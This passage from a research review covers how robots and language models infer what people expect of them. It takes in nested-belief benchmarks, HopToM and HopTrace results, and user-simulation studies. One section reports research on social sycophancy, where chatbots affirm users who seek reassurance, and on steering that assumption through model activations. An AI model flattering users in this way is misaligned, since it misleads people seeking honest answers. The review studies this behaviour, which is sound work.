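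The researchers used data from ten participants to set the model's rewards, then tested it on the other 92. Given a participant's path and goal, the model ranked the correct view first 45.2% of the time (25% by chance) and in its top two 78.5% of the time (50% by chance).

Most of the program's errors came from confusing the stationary robot with the one heading for a fixed place, or the random robot with the chasing one. People can safely walk close to either robot in the first pair because they know where it will be, but either robot in the second pair might hit them. In the made-up example, the two safe views give every move the same value, so their probabilities stay equal however many detours the robot sees.

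A program that always distinguished safe from unsafe and then guessed between the two remaining options would be right 50% of the time. The real program did slightly worse, so the paths seem to have revealed mainly whether a participant thought the robot was dangerous. That may be enough for a robot that only has to avoid frightening people, but not for a good ĥ, because someone who thinks the robot is parked and someone who thinks it is going somewhere feel equally safe but expect different next moves.

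Like the study by Parekh and colleagues, this one doesn't include a comparison with the egocentric baseline. That baseline would have been right every time, because participants had just learned the robot's real strategy. The result shows that people's movements carry information about their expectations, but not that a robot benefits from using that information.

### When two explanations fit the same step

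Brooks and Szafir also hoped that allowing for different views of the robot would help the program infer where a person was going. They had it calculate a probability for every pair of goal and view, then add up the probabilities of the pairs that shared a goal. They compared this with a simpler method that assumed people treat the robot as a stationary obstacle. The two methods performed about the same overall, though the simpler one did slightly better early in a path and theirs did slightly better later.

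A single step to the left shows why the joint method might not help. Suppose the step has a probability of 80% if the person is going to the left-hand goal, whatever she thinks of the robot. If she is going to the middle goal, it has a probability of 10% if she thinks the robot is safe and 50% if she thinks it is dangerous. If all four combinations of goal and belief are equally likely beforehand, the joint method gives the left-hand goal a probability of 73%. The simpler method, which assumes she thinks the robot is safe, gives it 89%.

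The simpler method looks better if she is really going left and worse if she is only avoiding the robot. These differences could largely cancel out over many trials, and by the time she is close to her goal, both methods give that goal a probability near 100%. The step is also weak evidence of how she views the robot, since it raises the probability that she considers the robot dangerous only from 50% to 59%.

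Behaviour alone doesn't determine both what a person wants and what she expects. This is a problem of identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if enough data would determine it. Rawat and Rust (2026) review the problem in economics and machine learning in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. With 10 situations and 4 actions, a complete record of how often a person takes each action in each situation contains 30 independent numbers. Describing her rewards, her beliefs about what happens next and her discount factor takes 431. Watching her for longer makes the 30 numbers more precise but doesn't add any.

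Expectations are easier to infer when the reward is known. Rawat and Rust give the example of professional tennis players choosing where to serve. Because a server clearly wants to win the game, researchers could infer from these choices how the server thought each kind of serve affected the chance of winning. They also had to make some assumptions about the form of those beliefs. In Brooks and Szafir's main result, the program also had access to each participant's goal.

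Even when a person's goal is known, several different beliefs can explain her actions. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, inferred how people believed a control system worked from the way they used it. If a person does only one task, a program can explain everything she does by supposing she thinks every action leads straight to the target. To narrow the possibilities, Reddy and colleagues suggest watching her do several tasks with known goals, or assuming that her beliefs are close to the truth. In a study of 12 people playing a moon-landing game, the inferred beliefs explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did.

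A robot could use either remedy, but the second brings back a weaker form of the egocentric baseline. A robot that assumes people's expectations are close to its actual policy will be slow to recognise when someone's expectations are badly wrong.

Whether the ambiguity matters depends on the robot's task. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a program that only needs to imitate someone can do so with the wrong explanation of her behaviour. Similarly, a robot that only needs to predict a step to the left can use any combination of goal and view that predicts it. But a robot that has to decide whether to reassure her needs to know which combination is right.

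An AI may need to observe quite a lot of a person's behavior. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) found that a few actions often fail to identify a single set of preferences once a program allows for false beliefs and biases. But some situations reveal more than others. The robot in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) calculates where people with different goals would act most differently, because a person's next action there best distinguishes between those goals.

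The same approach should work for expectations. If someone stands directly in front of a robot, we can infer that they think it is parked rather than following a fixed route, because they would be comfortable there only if they thought it was parked. We can't infer this from someone passing beside the robot, since people with either expectation might do that.

### Combining what she saw with what she did

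Brooks and Szafir suggest using their method to correct the predictions of an open-loop model. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) describes a robot that makes open-loop predictions of what a person knows about the objects in a building. The robot keeps one map of what it has seen and another of what it estimates the person has seen. When the person reappears, the robot estimates her route and adds the objects she would have passed to the second map.

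In the merging example, the car can correct its estimate of the driver's expectation by observing her speed. Her expectation of a merge is 0.64 if she saw the car drift towards the lane marking, and still 0.10 if she was looking in her mirror. Suppose the car estimates an 80% chance that she saw the drift, which makes ĥ 0.53. She then keeps her speed. If drivers who saw the drift keep their speed 30% of the time, and drivers who missed it do so 90% of the time, the chance that she saw it falls to 57%, and ĥ falls to 0.41.

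The correction depends on those two percentages. A driver may also keep her speed because she is in a hurry, and she would then look like someone who had missed the drift, even if she fully expected the merge. The car can reduce this error by accounting for impatient drivers, but then her speed will change its estimate less.

### A learner that tracks what its teacher thinks it knows

Callaghan and colleagues apply the inverse step to a different action, choosing what to teach. The cards in their sorting task have four features (colour, fill, number and shape), each with three values. A rule uses one feature and assigns one of its values to each bin. For example, red cards might go in bin 1 and blue cards in bin 2, while green cards can go in either. This makes 24 possible rules.

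Suppose the teacher has this colour rule in mind and puts a red card with one solid diamond in bin 1. That leaves 16 possible rules. If she then puts a blue card with one solid diamond in bin 2, 9 rules are left, because only the colour has changed. A blue card that also differs in shape, fill and number would leave 12. A second copy of the first card would leave all 16, though she may see it as further support for the rule.

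The learner considers two biases that could affect her choices:

- The representativeness heuristic is the habit of judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles what one has in mind. A teacher who relies on it keeps playing red and blue cards because they resemble her rule, and overlooks the cards that would rule out shape or number.
- Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for what fits one's existing beliefs. It leads the teacher to expect the learner to talk about red and blue, and not about diamonds.

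The learner models both biases by assuming that an observation seems more likely to the teacher the more its features resemble those of the rule. Representativeness changes what she thinks the learner concludes from her cards, and confirmation bias changes what she concludes from the learner's statements.

The learner keeps a probability for each combination of a rule and a model of the teacher. The rule doesn't change during a session, so the update after each card is, in simplified form,

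new b(rule, teacher model) is proportional to P(card | rule, teacher model) · b(rule, teacher model)

For each teacher model, the learner also updates its estimate of what that teacher would now think the learner believes. If the real teacher plays the cards a biased teacher would play, the learner assigns more probability to the biased models.

By default, the learner gives feedback in a confidence statement, such as "I think the Class is Shape." The statement begins with "I know", "I think" or "I'm unsure if", depending on how certain the learner is, and concerns a feature the learner would gain a lot from settling. The learner adds an understanding statement when the teacher seems to be wrong about what it believes. For example, the learner might give a probability of 0.5 to the rule being about colour, but calculate that the teacher thinks it gives 0.9. It weights this gap of 0.4 by the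 probabilities of the teacher models that produced it, and adds the statement if the result passes a threshold. The statement tells the teacher what she seems to want the learner to know, and what else is still possible.

In a simulation with a biased teacher, the learner finally assigned a probability of 0.99 to the correct model of the teacher. With an unbiased teacher it reached 0.9, but along the way it told her that she seemed to want it to know something it was unsure of. The learner can evidently suspect a misunderstanding even when the teacher has neither bias.

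### What changed for the teachers

Callaghan and colleagues analysed data from 30 of the 35 participants, leaving out three who had not understood the task and two whose software had failed. They scored each card by dividing the information it gave the learner by the information the best available card would have given.

One baseline learner copied the second-order model's timing and the other used random timing, so the researchers could separate the effect of timing from the effect of content. After single statements, which had the same form for all three learners, people chose more informative cards with either learner that used the model's timing than with the one that used random timing. The second-order learner's advantage after double statements suggests that content also helped.

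Participants' confidence that the learner was learning averaged 2.45 after feedback from the second-order learner, and 2.47 and 2.15 after feedback from the two baseline learners. Session length and the time taken to choose a card were about the same for all three learners. There was weak evidence that people needed fewer cards with the second-order learner (p = 0.08 across the three conditions).

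Two other measures show more directly whether teachers misjudged what the learner knew, which is what the learner was trying to correct. Teachers who try to end the session too early overestimate the learner's knowledge, and those who keep playing cards after the learner has learned the rule underestimate it. Teachers tried to end early slightly less often with the second-order learner, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.10). The number of unnecessary cards did not differ. The feedback clearly improved the teaching, but there is little sign that it helped teachers judge the learner's knowledge more accurately. Callaghan and colleagues think the task may have been too simple to show larger effects.

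In an earlier proposal from the same group, *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2025), the learner would estimate how rationally the teacher interprets its feedback and how rational she thinks the learner is. A teacher who thinks the learner is irrational may ignore its feedback and work through the cards in a fixed order. The learner would notice this and choose feedback that shows her it is following the lesson. The paper describes planned experiments but has no results.

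It represents each degree of rationality by a temperature, as in the noisy-rational model. The specific biases in the 2026 version seem to be an improvement because they also predict which poor cards a teacher will choose.

### Two-way value alignment

An earlier system drew inferences from people's responses and also explained the robots' reasoning. In the game from *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022), three robot scouts look for a safe path across an unknown map. They must balance saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring and collecting resources. Only the human commander knows how much each goal matters. In every round, each scout proposes a move, and the commander accepts or rejects it.

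The scouts interpret her answers at two levels. At the first, they assume she accepts proposals that serve her important goals. At the second, they assume she is teaching them. She can answer three proposals in eight possible combinations, and the scouts assume she picks the one that would bring their estimate closest to her real priorities. They therefore also learn from the seven combinations she didn't choose.

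Yuan and colleagues analysed 135 participants in three equal groups. One group saw only the proposals, another also saw brief explanations, and the third saw full explanations of the benefits, the drawbacks and the scouts' current priorities. The researchers compared the scouts' ranking of the four goals with the true ranking, using a score that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The score was 0.2 without explanations, 0.4 with brief ones and 0.5 with full ones. Trust in the scouts did not differ significantly between the groups.

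Participants also used sliders to show what they thought the scouts' priorities were. These estimates became more accurate during the game in both groups that saw explanations, but not in the group that saw only proposals. The formula for the scouts' second level of inference assumes that a commander knows what the scouts currently believe, because she needs to know this to choose the answers that would correct them best. This is the egocentric baseline again, and the sliders suggest that it was a poor assumption for a third of the participants.

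Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, criticise similar earlier methods for the same assumption. In their own method, the person has to estimate the robot's belief from its past actions. The algorithm tracks that estimate with 100 samples, and in simulations the robot learned the person's preferences more accurately than it did with three existing methods.

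This worked only when the simulated people were fairly rational. When they acted too randomly, they and the robot never agreed about what the robot believed. The most rational people reached agreement fastest, after about 80 steps, but the robot then understood their preferences less well than those of somewhat less rational people. Li and colleagues suggest this is because highly rational people take fewer actions that teach the robot anything. So a person can know what a robot believes about her even when the robot is wrong. No real people took part, so the study doesn't show whether anyone tracks a robot's beliefs this way.

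*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) uses a similar hierarchy for a robot helper. The helper first imagines a simple robot that takes people's actions at face value, then a person who chooses her actions with that robot in mind. It interprets the real person's actions as if she were choosing them in the same way. The helper can misread her if she isn't trying to teach it anything. For example, someone who steps round a robot may be signalling that it is in the way, or may not be thinking about it at all.

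### Asking people instead

A robot could also ask people what they expect. Brooks and Szafir call this intrusive and potentially inefficient, but their experiment depended on it. They used one question about the robot's next move to check that participants had the right view, while their program identified the view from a whole path less than half the time. This comparison slightly overstates how well asking works, because participants had just read the answer.

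Asking people what they expect also avoids much of the identifiability problem. If a nurse says she expects the robot to wait, the robot doesn't have to work out whether she is walking quickly because she expects that or because she is late. But the question can change her expectation. If the robot asks whether she thinks it will wait, she may start to wonder whether it will.

How hard it is to ask people what they expect depends on the situation. Yuan and colleagues put their slider questions to participants after every second round of proposals, about eight times in an average game, and the scouts could have used the answers. A car can't question a driver in the next lane this way. *Why Report Failed Interactions With Robots?!* (2025) recommends questionnaires before an experiment, along with interviews and informal discussions, and warns that expectations are likely to change over time.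 A robot could use answers given beforehand as the starting belief that an open-loop model needs, then update it from what the person does.

The understanding statements in the card-sorting task were halfway between inferring and asking, because the learner told the teacher what it thought she wanted it to know. But she could respond only by playing another card or trying to end the session, so she couldn't tell the learner directly that it had misread her.

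## How well language models track nested beliefs

The card-sorting learner kept separate probabilities for what it believed and what the teacher thought it believed because its designers programmed it to. Developers don't program such records into a language model, so its answers about who believes what in a described situation depend on what it learned in training. Researchers test how well models track beliefs mostly with stories like the ones psychologists tell children.

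In a made-up example, Amy and Ben put a cake in the fridge, and Ben goes out. Amy moves the cake to the cupboard and goes out too. Then Ben comes back, finds the cake and moves it to the oven. Where does Amy think Ben thinks the cake is?

The answer is the fridge, where the cake was when Amy last knew Ben had seen it. Amy herself believes the cake is in the cupboard, and Ben believes it is in the oven, where it really is. A model therefore can't get this question right by answering a simpler one, as it can in many published tests.

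### Adult-level scores and altered stories

In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2024) gave five language models and a large group of British adults seven short stories, each with statements to mark as true or false. They count the reader's state of mind as the first order, so their third order is what this report calls the second order. At that level, OpenAI's GPT-4 got 95% of the statements right and people got 93%. Across all levels, GPT-4 got 89% right and people got 90%.

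The human scores come from majority votes of about 50 people on each statement in each version of the test. Majority voting probably raises the human score above a typical person's, which makes the comparison harder for GPT-4. The report also states that GPT-4 beat people at the deepest level, by 93% to 82%, but that difference was not statistically significant.

Ullman (2023) had already challenged results of this kind in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, by changing small details in stories that a GPT-3 model could solve. In one story, a character reads the wrong label on a bag and believes it. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that she could see what was inside, the model still answered that she would believe the label.

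Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed such stories one step at a time to find out why models failed. The models often did not infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognises its contents. The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that spelling out such implications resolves many of the errors, so at least some of the failures came from misunderstanding containers rather than from failing to track beliefs.

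Newer models fail less easily. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) found that GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek R1 made no mistakes on three second-order false-belief stories. They also wrote new stories with seven types of alteration, and the models handled five types well. In a story of one of the other two types, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is out. Every model predicted that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues count this as wrong, apparently because the flower is in plain view on the suitcase.

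### Four nested clauses, one event

The altered stories show that a model can fail for reasons that have little to do with beliefs. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can also pass without keeping the layers of belief apart. One example is the question of where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. If all four watched the cake's last move together, and all know that the others did, the answer is wherever they saw it go, so a reader can answer the question from that one event despite its four nested clauses.

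To measure this, You and colleagues take the chain of people in a question and shorten it to the first person, then the first two, and so on up to the full chain. For each shortened chain, they find the latest event that settles the belief. If event s₁ settles the first, s₂ the second and sₖ the full chain, then

effective order = the number of different events among s₁, s₂, …, sₖ

In the story of Amy and Ben, moving the cake to the cupboard determines what Amy believes, and putting it in the fridge determines what she thinks Ben believes. These are two different events, so the effective order is 2. If Ben had watched Amy move the cake, and nothing had happened afterwards, that move would determine both beliefs and the effective order would be 1.

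You and colleagues calculated the effective order of the deepest questions in three existing tests.

| Test | Nested beliefs per question | Questions | Average effective order | Questions with a different event for every layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 2 | 1,998 | 1.36 | 36.2% |
| ExploreToM | 2 | 3,298 | 1.07 | 6.6% |
| Hi-ToM | 4 | 120 | 2.07 | 2.5% |

When one event determines both layers of a second-order question, the answer always matches what the first person believes, so a model can ignore the second person and still be right. This is true of about 64% of ToMi's second-order questions and 93% of ExploreToM's. In most of the ExploreToM cases, the characters see different things, but the object doesn't move in the meantime.

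Questions that depend on different events can still have the same answer. In two thirds of Hi-ToM's second-order questions, the right answer is also the answer to a first-order question or the object's real location.

You et al. also examined the test by Street et al., using a language model to mark which event supports each belief. The second-order statements had an average effective order of only 1.07, so GPT-4's 95% score on them is weak evidence that it can keep two people's views apart. At the deepest level, the average was 2. In 10 of the 21 true statements with at least three layers, the story states the nested belief outright.

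Questions with a low effective order can be realistic, since people often see the same things. But an AI needs second-order prediction most when its user has missed something, like the driver who was looking in her mirror when the car drifted, and a test full of events that everyone sees includes few such cases.

### What happens when the shortcuts are gone

You et al. built a test called HopToM, deciding who would see what before writing the stories. It has 100 underlying situations, each told once as a narrative and once as a dialogue. Each text comes with five questions, from first to fifth order, in which each layer depends on a different event. Each text also has four control questions with shortcuts. The models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list, and the researchers did not ask them to reason at length first. The table gives the percentage of questions without shared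 events that the models answered correctly.

| Model | First order | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| Average | 73.5 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 20.0 | 21.9 |

The second-order results matter more here than the more dramatic collapse at fourth order, because few people will ever need an AI to follow four layers of belief. On second-order questions, the same type as the one about Amy and Ben, the best of the current models tested was wrong 38% of the time, and the average model was wrong more than half the time.

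The researchers studied errors most closely in two open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. At second order, most wrong answers gave the second person's own belief, which in the cake story would be "oven". Five-year-olds made the same mistake in the story of Ayla and Murat. If Amy were a user and Ben the AI, the egocentric baseline would also produce "oven", because it uses the AI's own belief as the one Amy attributes to it.

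At fourth order, 75% of Gemma's errors and 50% of Qwen's repeated the answer to a shorter chain of beliefs. To see what these errors depended on, the researchers blocked the models' access to one paragraph at a time. In over 80% of these errors, hiding the paragraph that supports the shorter chain had the largest effect on the answer. Hiding the paragraph that should have decided the full question made almost no difference, so the models had relied on evidence about the wrong person's view.

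Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, offer a possible reason why simpler stories don't cause this trouble. In Qwen2.5-14B, they found components that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world, and these behaved similarly for false beliefs and false photographs. Such a mechanism could detect that a belief is out of date, but it might be less useful for tracking who knows that the belief is out of date.

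The HopToM scores also depend heavily on the question format. Claude Opus 5.5's score on the narratives, including control questions, rose from 34% with open answers to 92% when it chose from seven options. GPT-6 Sol gained only 3 points, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 6. You and colleagues prefer open answers because options provide clues. But the wrong options were places or states mentioned in the story, sometimes including the answer to a shorter question, so elimination alone seems unlikely to explain a 58-point gain. An AI estimating h usually has a list of options too, since it knows which actions it is choosing between.

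Time to reason helps as well. You et al. report results with extended thinking only for the two deepest orders, fourth and fifth, where average accuracy was about 60%, roughly three times as high as without it. When they instead prompted the models to work step by step, average accuracy at second order was 62%, although GPT-6 Sol, at 58%, did no better than without the prompt. A chatbot may have plenty of time to reason this way, but a self-driving car has little while merging into traffic.

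### Twenty people who could not look back

You et al. also gave three of the stories to 20 people recruited through a Chinese online panel. They correctly answered 31.7% of second-order questions without shared events, compared with 76.7% of the controls. Their accuracy rose to 58.3% at third order, then fell to 6.7% at fourth and 11.7% at fifth.

Some of the human errors must be failures of memory, because participants could not reread a story while answering its nine questions, whereas the models had the full text. The scores therefore don't show that GPT-6 Sol is twice as good as people at second-order questions. With only three stories, each order had only three different questions, which may be why people did worse at second order than at third. The gap between people's scores on the two kinds of question is more informative, because they answered both from memory. It suggests that shared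 events make nested questions much easier for people too.

### Writing down who saw what

The same researchers then tried dividing the work between a language model and an ordinary program. Their method, HopTrace, has the model read the story once and write a record of each event, with who learned of it and who knew that they had. For the cake story, the records would be:

1. Fridge: Amy and Ben, together.
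2. Cupboard: Amy only.
3. Oven: Ben only.

To find out where Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is, the program searches backwards for the latest event that Amy believes Ben knows about. It rejects the third event because Amy wasn't there and the second because Ben wasn't, so it uses the first. If Ben had secretly watched Amy through the window during the second event, the record would show that he saw her but not that she saw him. The program could then use that event to work out what Ben thinks Amy thinks, but not what Amy thinks Ben thinks.

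This is close to what Dissing and Bolander's robot did with dynamic epistemic logic, and it has a similar guarantee that correct records lead to a correct answer. On a sample of 90 questions, the program scored 100% with correct records and 73% with records written by models, so the errors came from the models' reading of the story.

On the deepest questions, HopTrace averaged 70% at fourth order and 81% at fifth, compared with 48% and 43% for the best rival method at each order. The results at second order were uneven. HopTrace needs one call to the model per story, while TimeToM, which tracks beliefs over time, and RecToM, which questions the model recursively, each need more than 30.

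| Second-order accuracy (%) | Step-by-step prompt | TimeToM | RecToM | HopTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 58 | 83 | 74 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 75 | 75 | 65 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63 | 64 | 61 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68 | 48 | 49 | 69 |
| Average | 62.0 | 67.5 | 64.8 | 67.0 |

With GPT-6 Sol, the strongest model on this test, TimeToM beat HopTrace by 13 points. That gap is weak evidence because the 100 narratives are ten variants each of ten story patterns, and a method that mishandles one pattern can lose 10 points. Still, for an AI that only needs to track second-order beliefs, HopTrace's clearest advantage is its lower token use, about a twentieth of TimeToM's, rather than its accuracy.

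### Knowing what a partner believes and acting on it

A model may correctly predict what others think or do but fail to act well on that prediction. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, call the first ability literal theory of mind and the second functional theory of mind. They had models play simple games with simple partners and found that either ability could be good while the other was poor. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the knowing-doing gap.

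A model can give a correct answer and still be wrong about someone's beliefs. In an example from *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026), Alice moves a ball from a box to a basket while Bob is away. A model correctly predicts that Bob will look in the box, but its output also includes the false claim that Bob thinks Alice believes the ball is in the basket. That mistake wouldn't matter until Bob had to predict what Alice would do.

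In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) put teams of models in a simulated house, where they could enter only certain rooms, knew different facts and could send few messages. The researchers kept only tasks that models could complete when every agent knew everything. None of seven models solved any of the hard tasks in all three attempts, though the models correctly answered 45% of questions about one another's knowledge. The researchers traced 37 of 40 failures to problems such as withheld information. In one task, an agent opened a fridge as planned but never told the teammates who needed to know.

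Comparing 0% with 45% exaggerates the gap, because the 0% counts only tasks solved three times in a row, while the 45% is an average. On single attempts, the models solved between 3% and 8% of the hard tasks. The researchers had also generated these tasks mostly from examples that models had failed. On the standard tasks, the two Gemini models did better at acting than at answering. Gemini Pro, for example, solved 39% of the tasks and answered 28% of the questions correctly. This fits the argument of Riemer and colleagues that either ability can be stronger than the other, but it doesn't show that acting is always harder.

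A simpler game comes closer to second-order prediction. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, by Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), two copies of a model try to pick the same word without communicating. One plays a tailor and the other a surgeon, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". The best choice depends on what each knows:

- If both know who the other is, they should pick "stitches", which suits both.
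- If only the tailor knows who the other is, they should pick "scalpel".
- If neither knows, they should pick "bicycle", which has nothing to do with either.

In the second case, the surgeon has to realise that the tailor knows the surgeon's profession and will expect "scalpel". This would be a second-order prediction if the tailor were a person. Gemini 3.1 Pro found the expected word almost every time in the first two cases. Most of the other 13 models, many of them small, found it in only 20% to 30% of games in the second case, usually because the tailor forgot how little the surgeon knew. When neither player knew the other, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless it was prompted to think about what the other player knew. In many failed games, the models had tracked both players' knowledge correctly but still chose different words.

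Gemini 3.1 Pro had some help because it also wrote the professions and word lists. Every model was also paired with itself, so a player could do well by assuming that its partner reasoned the same way. A human partner might reason differently and find "fabric" the obvious choice for a surgeon who has just been thinking about bandages.

### The model as the one being predicted

In story tests, nobody is predicting what the model itself will do. It reads about Amy and Ben, and the story includes everything that each of them saw. An AI working with Amy would have to find out what she had noticed and what she expects of AI systems in general. It would also need probabilities, because she may be only fairly sure what it will do. You and colleagues leave uncertain beliefs to future work. In the final version of their paper, Street and colleagues (2026) warn that good scores on third-person stories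 may not carry over to conversation.

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in a repeated game against an opponent that predicts them. The language model plays an employee who chooses each day whether to work or shirk, while an algorithm playing the employer learns from those choices when to inspect. To do well, the employee has to consider how today's choice will change what the employer expects tomorrow. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. A computational model with such second-order beliefs fitted GPT-5's choices better than simpler models did, though it switched between working and shirking less often than GPT-5.

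In rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 beat algorithms at three levels of sophistication by a wider margin than people did. It was also the only player to do better as its opponents became more sophisticated.

GPT-4.1 almost never worked in the employee game and earned far less than people. When the researchers first had it predict the employer's choice and then picked the best reply to that prediction, it earned as much as people did. This result, like the one from the coordination game, suggests that a model may need prompting to use what it can work out about others.

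The employer was still an algorithm that followed one rule for 150 rounds, and a model can learn such a rule from the results without any knowledge of people. A user who has never seen the AI at work has expectations that no story or game has described to the AI, so predicting them also takes knowledge of what people think AI systems are like.

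## Whether language models know what people expect of an AI

A robot could check how its plan will look to someone by having a language model play that person. If the model predicted that the plan would look odd, the robot could choose another before acting. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati tried this with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo in late 2023 (*Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, 2024).

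The researchers wrote 20 situations about explicable, legible, predictable and obfuscatory behaviour. Obfuscatory behaviour keeps an observer from telling which of several goals the robot has. In one, a robot called Fetch has to carry a block to a place on its left or one on its right. It picks up the block and takes one step left. The model had to say whether a human observer would find this legible, then choose the right explanation from a list.

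A hundred people answered the same questions, 20 for each of five settings. Their average accuracy was at least 69%, except on two of the package-delivery situations. GPT-4's answers were statistically indistinguishable from theirs, and participants mostly agreed with its explanations. But with 20 situations, the test could have detected only a large difference. It also compared the overall mix of answers, not whether GPT-4 and the participants agreed about each situation.

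GPT-4 did much worse when Verma and colleagues altered the situations. In one version, they added a sentence saying that the observer could not see the robot, and added "can't say" to the possible answers. GPT-4 chose "can't say", the correct answer, in only one of the 20 situations. Irrelevant details, such as a label on the robot reading "Not a Legible Agent", also lowered its accuracy for all four kinds of behaviour. When the researchers asked each question ten times at the most random setting, GPT-4 kept switching between yes and no, but that setting would make almost any model inconsistent.

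People handled similar changes better, though the researchers tested this in only one situation, which 20 new participants watched on video. When the picture was too blurred to make out the robot, 75% of them answered "can't say". A version of GPT-4 that can process images reported that it couldn't see the robot, but still got the question about legibility wrong. This comparison is fairer than the written test, because people were never given the altered questions in writing alone.

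No one seems to have repeated this experiment with current models. De Haan and colleagues found that newer models handle most alterations to false-belief stories well, so they may not share GPT-4's failures.

Even a perfect score would not have shown that GPT-4 knows what people expect. In one situation about explicable behaviour, the prompt states that the observer expects the robot to go down three squares and then right two. The robot takes another route because of obstacles the observer doesn't know about, and the model only has to detect that the two routes differ. The prompt already supplies the observer's expectation, h, which a robot would need the model to estimate.

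Developers also test AI agents cheaply by having language models play the customers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 such models with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The models gave more information at the start than people did, pushed back less when something went wrong, and often rated the agent more favourably. An AI that relied on such models would probably overestimate how easy its users are to please.

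*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The models were worst at standing in for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. An AI might therefore misjudge some groups of users more than others.

### Asking a person and asking an AI

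In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) studied social sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to affirm users who ask whether they did something wrong. They compared what people expect of an AI with what models assume about their users.

In their user study, participants read questions such as "This headache is probably nothing, right?", where the asker wants reassurance but doesn't say so. In one condition, participants chose the kind of support the asker was mainly seeking. In the other, they imagined asking an AI system the question and chose the kind of support they would mainly expect from it. Three participants answered each question in each condition.

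The table gives results for 48 questions of this kind. The last row shows the average scores, from 0 to 1, that language models gave when asked to estimate how much the user was seeking each kind of support.

| | Information or guidance | Validation or reassurance | Emotional support |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, judging what the asker seeks | 6% | 65% | 29% |
| People, imagining that they ask an AI | 42% | 36% | 21% |
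| Language models' average score | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.76 |

Information was the most common answer when people imagined asking an AI and the least common when they did not. Cheng and colleagues found a smaller difference with 50 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. For those posts, 54% of answers named reassurance or emotional support when people imagined asking an AI, compared with 68% otherwise. When a question explicitly asked for analysis, such as which symptoms distinguish harmless headaches from worrying ones, nearly 80% of answers named information in both conditions.

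The two conditions differ in the question as well as the listener. Participants judged what somebody else was seeking in one condition and what they themselves would expect to get in the other. Someone may want comfort from a chatbot and still expect only facts. A second experiment mostly avoids this problem. Annotators rated what the writer of a text was looking for, and the researchers described the text as either "a message" or "a user message to an AI". Across 90 texts on a wider range of subjects, annotators again thought people wanted more information and practical help from an AI. The difference between the two kinds of listener therefore seems real, though its size is uncertain.

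### Whether the models overlook the difference

The prompt told the models that they were AI assistants talking to a human, and they still scored validation highest on the 48 questions. However, a model could score all three kinds of support highly, whereas each participant had to choose one. On the Reddit posts, the models' average scores were 0.76 for information, 0.73 for validation and 0.67 for emotional support, so they seem to have slightly favored information there.

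Cheng and colleagues report that the models leaned towards reassurance on both sets of questions. They counted how often the average of six scores they linked to sycophancy exceeded the average of three others. One of those three was for practical assistance, such as making a booking. The models scored it close to zero, and participants in the main study could not choose it. Without that score, the published averages would point the other way on both sets, although the six also include some low scores, such as the one for companionship. The evidence that models misjudge what people want from an AI is therefore weaker than the evidence that people want different things from an AI and from a person.

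The researchers also asked models for three short, free-form descriptions of the user, with probabilities. On the personal questions, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase. For the Reddit posts, it appeared in 28% of GPT-4o's answers and 27% of Gemini's. On a sample of ordinary chatbot requests, the most common phrases were mostly about creative writing, so the models' assumptions vary with the type of request.

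### Changing the assumption inside the model

Cheng and colleagues trained linear probes to find out whether these assumptions affect a model's answers. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a model's activations that predicts some quantity, here the score for one assumption. On average, the probes explained 64% of the variation in the scores from the activations of a large Llama model, and 50% from those of a smaller one.

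The weights in a probe also define a direction, like the ones that Karny and colleagues used to score chatbots' traits. The researchers added a multiple of this direction to the model's activations while it was writing:

steered activations = original activations + α · probe direction

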